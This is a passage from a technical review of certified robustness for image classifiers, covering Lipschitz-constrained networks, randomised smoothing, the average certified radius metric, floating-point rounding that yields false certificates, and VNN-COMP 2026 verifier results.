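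The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes certificates of this kind for any $p$-norm. If each logit has Lipschitz constant 1 under L∞, the margin between two logits has constant at most 2, so a margin of 0.08 certifies every radius below 0.04, including 8/255. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a certificate takes a single forward pass, whereas branch and bound takes hours for a test set.

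A small enough $K$ is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound for the whole network, but seven layers with a constant of 2 give 128, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. SortNet avoids this growth by using L∞ distances instead of weighted sums. If no entry of a layer's input $z$ changes by more than $\delta$, its distance $\|z-w\|_\infty$ to stored values $w$ changes by at most $\delta$, so stacking such layers keeps the constant at 1. Training is harder because only the entry with the largest difference affects the output, so most weights receive no gradient. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is about eight percentage points lower than AD-CERT's.

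For the L2 norm, orthogonal matrices serve the same purpose, since they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates such matrices directly during training and replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features. This reduces computation enough to train networks with billions of parameters. The table compares its CIFAR10 networks with BRONet, a 2025 network, at the usual L2 radii. Some versions also trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model.

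| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean (%) | Certified, 36/255 (%) | Certified, 72/255 (%) | Certified, 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68M | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68M | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
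| LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The synthetic images helped more than the new design or the larger size. They raised the 256M network's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 11.6 points. Without them, increasing the network from 64M to 256M parameters lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. AD-CERT and the CTBENCH networks train only on the standard 50,000 images, so some of the difference between the two families may come from the data.

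These percentages are for L2 perturbations, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the L∞ table. But an L2 certificate at 108/255 also covers every L∞ change of up to $(108/255)/\sqrt{3072}\approx1.95/255$. The largest LipNeXt network is therefore provably correct on at least 55.8% of images at almost 2/255 under L∞, with 92.7% clean accuracy. AD-CERT certifies about nine percentage points more at 2/255, but its clean accuracy is 13.5 points lower.

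### Two gaps between proof and attack

Adversarially trained networks still have higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 than certified networks can prove. Part of that difference is robustness that the certified network may have but the verifier failed to prove. The rest arises because certified training produces a network that does worse under attack. Melis and colleagues compare each AD-CERT network with its adversarially trained teacher, which has the same design, and their figures separate the two parts:

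| Setting | Teacher, clean (%) | Teacher, attacked (%) | AD-CERT, certified (%) | Lower accuracy under attack (points) | Unproved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 98.53 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 93.98 | −0.81 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 65.08 | 4.02 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 35.84 | 5.30 | 0.85 |

At 2/255 the two parts are similar in size, but at 8/255 a better verifier could gain very little. There, AD-CERT misclassifies 46.31% of the test images without any perturbation and attacks succeed on another 17.00%, and no verifier can certify any of these images.

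The teacher's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, so the certified networks may lose less robustness than the table suggests. On MNIST at 0.3, AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 93.98% exceeds its teacher's upper bound, so AD-CERT is the more robust of the two on these test images, and no new attack can change that. Likewise, SortNet, with a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, is more robust than the PGD network in CTBENCH, whose accuracy attacks had already reduced to 35.93%.

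The top CIFAR10 entry in RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255, 39.44 points more than AD-CERT can certify. Of those points, 0.85 are the difference between AD-CERT's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy, and 5.30 are the difference between AD-CERT and its teacher under attack. The remaining 33.29 points separate the small teacher from the RobustBench leader. Both networks were trained adversarially, so certified training can't explain that difference. How much of it certified training could recover with larger networks and more data is unknown, because interval errors grow quickly with depth.

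## Certificates from adding random noise

Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs a classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent label. If one label wins by a large enough margin, no small L2 change to the image can alter the result. This certificate relies only on the classifier's outputs, whereas those described so far require following a region of images through the network's layers or limiting how fast each layer's output can change.

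Most later work uses the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Write $f$ for the original network, known as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

so every pixel value gets its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At $\sigma=0.25$, the noise on a CIFAR10 image has an L2 length of about 14, while the certified radii are below 1.

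### The procedure

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Classify a few noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Classify a fresh and much larger set of noisy copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound $p$ on the candidate's true probability. The chance that the bound is too high is at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
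4. If $p>1/2$, return the candidate label and the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)\approx2$. The second set of copies has to be fresh because reusing the first set would give too high an estimate for a label that won partly by luck. An abstention counts as a failure in certified accuracy.

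The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier can label noisy images correctly. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, smoothed a CIFAR10 network at $\sigma=0.5$. The smoothed network classified 63.4% of images correctly when trained on noisy images and 8.4% when trained without noise, which is worse than giving every image the same label.

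A system in use needs only the label, which takes fewer noisy copies of the image than a certificate does. It abstains when the counts for the two leading labels are too close. An attacker can therefore force abstentions, even inside the certified radius, by moving an image to a point where the two labels nearly tie.

### Why the radius holds

Suppose the base classifier gives label A to noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p$. Moving the image by $\delta$ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same amount, and the certificate depends on how much probability A can lose as a result.

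The worst base classifier gives the other label to the points that become relatively more likely when the cloud moves. Those are the points furthest along the direction of $\delta$, so the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. For A to have probability $p$, the boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from $x$. After the move, A's probability is

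$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above 1/2 as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.977$, the boundary is 0.5 away. A move of 0.3 reduces A's probability to 0.79 at worst, and a move of 0.5 reduces it to one half. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible for somebody who knows only the class probabilities.

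The usual procedure treats all labels other than the leading one as a single rival with probability $1-p_A$, where $p_A$ is the leading label's probability. The full formula uses the runner-up's probability $p_B$ instead and gives a radius of $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. If the leading label has probability 0.45 and the runner-up 0.20, the usual procedure certifies no radius, while the full formula gives $0.36\,\sigma$. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the difference matters most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over many labels.

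### How the number of samples limits the radius

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, a finite sample can't show that the probability is exactly 1. With $n$ copies in agreement, the lower bound is $p=\alpha^{1/n}$. Take $\sigma=0.25$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the settings in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. Then

$$p=0.001^{1/10000}\approx0.99931,\qquad R=0.25\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99931)\approx0.80.$$

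No image can get a larger radius at these settings, even from a classifier that always gives the same answer.

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound $p$ | Largest radius at $\sigma=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 1.09 |

Classifying ten times as many noisy copies raises the largest radius that can be certified from 0.80 to 0.95. If 100 of the original 10,000 copies get a different label, the radius falls from 0.80 to about 0.55.

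More noise raises the limit in proportion to $\sigma$ and lowers the agreement needed for a given radius. For a radius of 0.5, the lower bound on agreement has to reach 97.7% at $\sigma=0.25$ but only 84.1% at $\sigma=0.5$. However, noisier images are harder to classify.

### What kind of guarantee this is

Li and colleagues call such a procedure probabilistic verification. If the smoothed classifier is not robust at an image, the procedure still certifies that image with probability at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.001$ and 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy. A deterministic verifier issues no false certificates except those caused by rounding errors, which the next section covers.

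Hu and colleagues consider even this rate too high for security-critical uses and add that lowering it takes many more samples. However, $p=\alpha^{1/n}$ when all copies agree, so going from one false certificate in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius. Their objection to the total computation is stronger. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR10 image with 100,000 samples, so certifying the full test set takes about 42 hours for one network at one noise level, whereas the Lipschitz networks of the previous section need one pass per image.

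The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network may be as easy to fool as before, and attacking it alone does not test the certificate.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Training a classifier on noisy images lowers its accuracy. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, so it can also denoise a given image. Its training images have the form $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$, with standard Gaussian noise $\eta$ and a constant $\alpha_t$ that shrinks as the step number $t$ grows. The method picks the step at which $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$, multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, removes the noise in one pass and classifies the result. The theorem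 still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

One pass worked better than the usual step-by-step process, which adds fresh noise at every step and fills in convincing details that weren't in the original image. At high noise levels even one pass can produce features of the wrong class, so the method helps most at small radii.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses the denoiser's errors. They draw random noise, change it by a gradient step to make the denoised image harder to classify, and train the classifier on the result. The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR10 in percent, with the best noise level for each radius. SmoothAdv (2019) trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

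| Method | Extra data | L2 0.25 | L2 0.5 | L2 0.75 | L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | No | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| SmoothAdv | Yes | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Diffusion, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | No | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Diffusion, fine-tuned vision transformer | Yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | No | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

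The two fine-tuned diffusion rows come from Carlini and colleagues, who certified all 10,000 test images with 100,000 samples each. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 500 random test images with 10,000 samples each. Certifying a subset is common because certification takes so much computation, and a later section covers the sampling error. Hedayatnia and colleagues beat the best earlier row by seven points at radius 1.0, which is more convincing than any ranking at 0.5, where the last four rows are within three points of one another.

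Under the same norm, smoothing certifies more images than the deterministic methods of the previous section, even at a larger radius. The fine-tuned vision transformer certifies 65.5% of images at radius 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% at radius 108/255 (about 0.42), with 92.7% clean accuracy.

### Choosing the noise for each image

With a single noise level, easy and hard images get the same amount of noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that certificates remain valid when the noise level differs between images, as long as it is constant throughout the region being certified. The system uses one smoothed network to choose the noise level and another to classify. Each gets half of the permitted failure probability, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. The table shows the results in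 percent on CIFAR10, with 10,000 samples and a diffusion denoiser without fine-tuning.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 19.34 | 10.30 | 4.89 |
| Chosen per image | 68.34 | 41.28 | 19.85 | 7.62 | 3.54 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit. Choosing the noise level per image gives one system that certifies some images at every radius in the table, but at each radius some fixed level does better. Fine-tuning the classifier raises the per-image results to 45.27% at radius 0.5 and 6.65% at radius 2.0. The 15.6% gain the paper reports at radius 0.5 over an earlier per-image method is relative. The increase is from 39.15% to 45.27%, or about six points.

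Carlini and colleagues reported 63.0% at radius 0.5 for the same combination of denoiser and vision transformer as in the first row, about six points more than the 57.02% listed there. They used ten times as many samples, but that only lowers the share of copies that must agree from about 98.2% to 97.9%, so other differences in the set-up probably matter too.

### A figure that does not fit

Lin and colleagues report much higher numbers, 81.1% at radius 0.5 and 75.2% at 1.0, from a network trained without noise. Their method replaces the noisy copies with a formula. It treats the network as linear around the image, approximates the resulting class probabilities by a standard distribution and samples from that distribution.

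The confidence bound therefore covers the approximation, not the noisy network. The paper's comparison suggests that the two differ greatly. At $\sigma=0.5$, a radius of 0.5 requires the network to give the correct label on at least 84.1% of an image's noisy copies. If the network did this for 81.1% of images, ordinary sampling would certify nearly all of those images, but on a network trained without noise it certifies only 0.8% of images. The 81.1% should not count as certified accuracy for the smoothed classifier.

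### From L2 to L∞

The largest possible L2 radius in the worked example, 0.80, becomes an L∞ radius of 3.7/255 when divided by $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$, as for LipNeXt. Covering the usual L∞ radius of 8/255 takes an L2 radius of 1.74, which at $\sigma=0.25$ would need trillions of samples, all given the same class. More noise makes that radius possible, but the best of the seven training methods that Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) compared in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* certified 23.1% of images at 1.75. Deterministic verifiers certify more images at 8/255, with 35.84% for AD-CERT and 40.39% for SortNet.

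Converting an L2 certificate to L∞ lowers certified accuracy much less at 2/255, where an L2 radius of 0.43 is enough. The fine-tuned vision transformer's 65.5% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 therefore also holds under L∞ at 2/255. This is slightly above AD-CERT's 65.08%, and the transformer's clean accuracy is 12 points higher, though it had extra training data. The Wide-ResNet without extra data has 63.8% certified and 85.9% clean accuracy.

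On MNIST, covering the usual L∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3 requires L2 radii of 2.8 and 8.4. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 92.0% of digits at an L2 radius of 1.25, which covers L∞ changes only up to 0.045.

An L2 result is easy to mistake for an L∞ result when both use the same radius. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) tests Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn the shape of their activation functions, and lists a certified accuracy of 79.78% on CIFAR10 at an L2 radius of 8/255. This radius allows one colour value to change by 8 on the 0–255 scale, or all 3,072 values to change by about a seventh of a unit each.

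### The average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarise a network by its average certified radius, the mean of $R$ over the test images, counting $R$ as zero for images the network gets wrong or abstains on. This average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Sun and colleagues found ten papers at major conferences between 2020 and 2024 that adapted the base network and claimed the best results. Seven based the claim on this average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

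They object that the average gives too much weight to gains on easy images. At $\sigma=1$ and 100,000 samples, raising an image's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising a hard image's probability from 0 to 0.76 adds the same amount, and raising it from 0 to 0.5 adds nothing.

The number of samples can change which of two classifiers ranks higher. Suppose there are two equally common classes and $\sigma=1$. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the images. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The constant classifier has the higher average certified radius with 50 samples (0.565 against 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

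To test whether this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues trained CIFAR10 networks to do well on easy images. They dropped hard images partway through training, used images with large radii more often, and searched for noise that fooled the network on images it usually got right. The table compares their method with plain training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, the best earlier method by this measure, all at $\sigma=0.5$. The last four columns are certified accuracies in percent.

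| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 20.6 |
| Easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

Training on easy images gives the highest average but the lowest accuracy at radius 0, more than nine points below plain noise. Both methods also certify over four times as many images at radius 1.75, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress. The average reflects that progress but hides the loss at small radii, where most users would want protection first. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius or, if the number of samples varies, the distribution of the correct label's probability across images.

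Hedayatnia and colleagues still use the measure and report a record average of 2.886 on MNIST at $\sigma=1$. With their 10,000 samples, no image can score above 3.20, so the average is at 90% of the maximum. More samples would raise it without any change to the network.

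## What verifiers leave undecided or get wrong

Smoothing certificates have a stated probability of being false. Deterministic verifiers come with no such probability, but their certified accuracies can still be too low or too high.

The figure is too low if some of the images the verifier left undecided at the time limit are robust, and too high if it wrongly certified others as robust. Images for which it found an adversarial example rightly count as failures.

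### Time limits

In an invented example, a verifier checks ten test images, all classified correctly. Six are robust, and the verifier takes 2, 5, 40, 200, 900 and 5,000 seconds to prove it. The other four have adversarial examples, which the verifier finds in 1, 1, 30 and 2,000 seconds.

| Time limit | Proved | Disproved | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2 | 2 | 6 | 20–80% |
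| 60 s | 3 | 3 | 4 | 30–70% |
| 1,000 s | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50–70% |
| 10,000 s | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% |

Certified accuracy triples from 20% to 60%, although the network stays the same. A faster processor has the same effect as a longer limit.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the share of images that α,β-CROWN left undecided, given 1,000 seconds per image, for four CIFAR10 networks trained with MTL-IBP. The disproved share follows by subtraction.

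| L∞ radius | Network | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Undecided (%) | Disproved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 10.92 |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 10.76 |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 20.36 |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 21.82 |

At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wide one's and almost a point higher than AD-CERT's. But the wide network may be more robust, because the upper bound on its robust accuracy is 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the standard network. At 8/255, the verifier left few images undecided, and certified accuracy is within 1.4 points of robust accuracy for both networks.

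### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

Most proofs treat pixels, weights and outputs as real numbers, but the program that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. Near one million, neighbouring numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to 0.03 and then subtracting it gives 0, while doing the same to 0.04 gives 0.0625.

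Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used floating-point rounding to produce false certificates from a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier compares an image's margin with the network's Lipschitz constant times the radius. It computes in exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network itself.

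Murray took an MNIST network, added $B=10^6$ to every neuron in the last hidden layer and gave the output layer biases that subtract the effect again. With $h$ for the hidden values, $W$ for the output weights and $\mathbf 1$ for a list of ones, the logits become

$$z=W(h+B\mathbf 1)-B\,W\mathbf 1=Wh.$$

In real arithmetic the two changes cancel, apart from a small effect on which ReLUs are active. The Lipschitz constant depends only on the weights, so the certificates hardly change. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the output layer now adds up values in the millions, so its rounding errors are about a million times larger than in the original network. Subtracting the bias removes the large values but not these errors.

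The altered network classified 98.33% of MNIST test images correctly, down from 98.40% before the change. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at an L2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network labels differently when run. On CIFAR10, at an L2 radius of 0.141, a similar change led to 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. All the images have ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers of false certificates may be higher.

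A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two images are.

The same search found no false certificates at these radii for the original networks. Murray could refute their certificates only by moving test images almost onto the decision boundary, and then only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. If rounding shifts every boundary by $2\times10^{-6}$ and the distances of 10,000 images from the boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected number of images that change sides at a given radius is 0.02. Rounding in the network is therefore a negligible concern for someone certifying a network they trained themselves in the ordinary way, but it matters much more if the network comes from a supplier who wants it to pass certification.

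Exact verifiers have the same weakness. Murray describes how Jia and Rinard obtained false certificates by searching for images whose distance from the decision boundary was almost exactly the chosen radius. Zombori and colleagues built networks that a complete verifier declared robust despite a hidden trigger. Szász and colleagues used features of the computing environment as the trigger, such as the order in which a processor adds numbers.

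Rounding can also undermine smoothing. The smoothing theorem assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images come from overlapping distributions of real numbers. On a computer, the last digits of a noisy pixel can reveal its original value. In 32-bit arithmetic, a noisy value near 0.3 can come from a black pixel plus 0.3 or a white pixel minus 0.7. Numbers near 0.7 are twice as far apart as numbers near 0.3, so about half the possible values near 0.3 can't come from the white pixel. A base classifier designed to exploit this can identify which image a noisy copy came from. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a case with a certified radius of 1.26 and an adversarial example at distance 0.8. It also proposes a version of smoothing that avoids the problem and gives very similar certificates for ordinary image classifiers.

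### What safe rounding costs

A certificate that accounts for rounding needs two corrections. The verifier must round its own bounds outward, with lower bounds going down and upper bounds going up, so that the computed interval always contains the true one. Without this, rounding can inflate a certified radius, and Jin and colleagues found adversarial examples inside such inflated radii. The verifier must also allow for rounding in the network. Murray does this by requiring

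$$m_j(x)>K_j\,\varepsilon+E_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the margin over class $j$, $K_j$ is its Lipschitz constant and $E_j$ limits the effect of rounding on the margin at every image within the radius. This check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted.

The extra term lowered certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on the original MNIST network and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR10. Measuring the network's rounding errors with a 64-bit run before deployment raised the CIFAR10 figure to 27.52%. The lost certificates may still be valid, because $E_j$ covers the worst possible rounding, which may never occur. The loss is large on CIFAR10 because the bound grows with the length of the image vector, which is up to 207 times the radius there.

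Running the networks in 64-bit arithmetic removed the loss on all the image datasets Murray tested, so it is the simplest remedy where the extra computation is practical.

GPUPoly, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, lost far more certified accuracy at 32 bits, falling from 41.26% to 3.00% on the same CIFAR10 network, even though Murray's version counted only part of the rounding. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to its bounds for every product in the network, and these allowances accumulate from layer to layer.

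### How VNN-COMP scores verifiers

Errors in a verifier's code can cause false proofs of any size. VNN-COMP, an annual competition, exposes some of them by running many verifiers on the same problems. Its 2026 regular track had 13 tools and 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, which for a robustness property is an adversarial example. It earns nothing for an undecided instance and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

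The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers check whether it is valid. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns 10 points.

Rounding complicates the check, because the verifier and the organisers' software can compute slightly different outputs for the same image. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance, but this changed the problem and meant that contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose the radius is 0.1, the tolerance is 0.0001 and the nearest adversarial example lies at 0.10005. One verifier could correctly prove that there is no adversarial example within 0.1, while another could return the one at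 0.10005, which the tolerance allows.

Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, every tool that reported a proof loses 150 points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the counterexample still earns 10 points, but other tools lose no points for it.

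Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. In a cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and two other tools found counterexamples for 17, so both answers earned points on at least one instance. None of the three tools lost points.

### Planted counterexamples

A benchmark with known counterexamples can test directly for false proofs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) includes 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at a total of 206 planted counterexamples and correct, robust answers almost everywhere else. Any verifier that reports a proof for an instance containing one of these counterexamples is wrong. The counterexamples must be hard to find, because many verifiers start with an attack and, if it succeeds, never run the code that produces proofs.

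VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 instances of this type on two new networks. The α,β-CROWN team, which won the competition overall, proposed the benchmark. The table shows the results for six of the tools.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
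| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most instances but came second here because of its one penalty. This was probably not for a false proof. No other tool answered that instance, so nobody had a valid counterexample that could have refuted a proof. Under the scoring rules, the likely explanation is that α,β-CROWN returned a counterexample and the organisers rejected it.

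NeuralSAT was penalized on eight instances, all of which had valid counterexamples. It could have reported false proofs or returned invalid counterexamples, and the published counts do not separate the two. The totals for the whole competition also combine these errors. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributes at least some of them to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

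Finding a planted counterexample shows that a verifier can search well, but its proving code may not have run. The results for PyRAT and CORA are therefore more informative about false proofs. PyRAT gave no answer on 38 of the 45 instances with valid counterexamples and CORA on all 45, but neither reported a false proof. SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then linear bounds, found no counterexamples, so an evaluator relying on PGD alone would have called all 45 instances robust.

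Another benchmark converts logic formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-hard does. Half of its 100 instances have a counterexample and half don't, so it tests whether a verifier wrongly reports a counterexample or wrongly rules one out. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a verifier still in development, got all 100 right.

### Hard cases from certified training

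The competition also included 60 instances from certified training, 40 on CIFAR10 and 20 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. Hard images are overrepresented by design. In preliminary runs, α,β-CROWN had left 30% of the sampled images undecided after 1,000 seconds, compared with 5% of all test images for the same networks. The percentages below therefore don't apply to ordinary test sets.

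| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 63.3 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 55.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 33.3 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 26.7 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 18.3 |

SuperSimple found as many adversarial examples as the winner but proved nothing, so these tools differ mainly in what they can prove. Twenty-one instances were not solved by any tool. On one image, Vibecheck took about four seconds to find an adversarial example that α,β-CROWN never found. An image that one verifier leaves undecided can be easy for another, so running a second verifier on the undecided images may be a better use of time than setting a longer time limit.

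This benchmark was new in 2026. Every instance in the 2025 soundness benchmark had a counterexample, while the 2026 version included some that verifiers could prove. Scores on the two benchmarks therefore can't show progress between 2025 and 2026.

The overall rankings allow a rough comparison. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won that year too, under the same points system, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026 the newcomer Vibecheck came second, PyRAT stayed third and NeuralSAT fell to fourth. Penalties reduced NeuralSAT's score to zero on two benchmarks. Without those penalties it would have scored about 1,866, ahead of PyRAT's 1,814. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, which suggests that the benchmarks, rules and competitors changed more than the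 program did.

### How far to trust a certified accuracy

Time limits have the largest measured effect of the problems described here on ordinary CIFAR10 networks, up to 14 points at 2/255, but they make a network look less robust than it is. False proofs are the problem that creates false assurance, and we have little evidence that they are common in the leading verifiers. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer and 3,164 correct ones, and Vibecheck had none wrong and 3,108 correct. These counts don't rule out false proofs on instances where nobody found a counterexample.

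One benchmark tests vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, on 200 CIFAR10 instances at radius 1/255. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or its code may contain an error. The benchmark's makers had removed the images on which a long PGD attack succeeded, and no tool found a counterexample for the rest, so ACT received full marks whether or not its proofs were correct. Ladner and colleagues include the makers' warning that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

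One check that takes little compute is to run strong attacks on every certified image, since a single success within the certified radius would refute the certificate. Another is to run the network on random images within that radius and compare each neuron's value with the verifier's bounds. If a value falls outside the bounds by more than rounding can explain, the verifier has made an error, even if the network's answer never changes. Both checks can find errors but can't prove that there are none.

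A second verifier gives stronger evidence if it shares no code with the first. SuperSimple uses a bounds library from the α,β-CROWN team, so an error in that library could affect both verifiers. Writing an independent verifier has also become much easier. Vibecheck, built in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, came second overall. Rerunning the certified images through such a tool would be a reasonable check on a published accuracy, though two programs can still share an assumption, such as exact real-number arithmetic.

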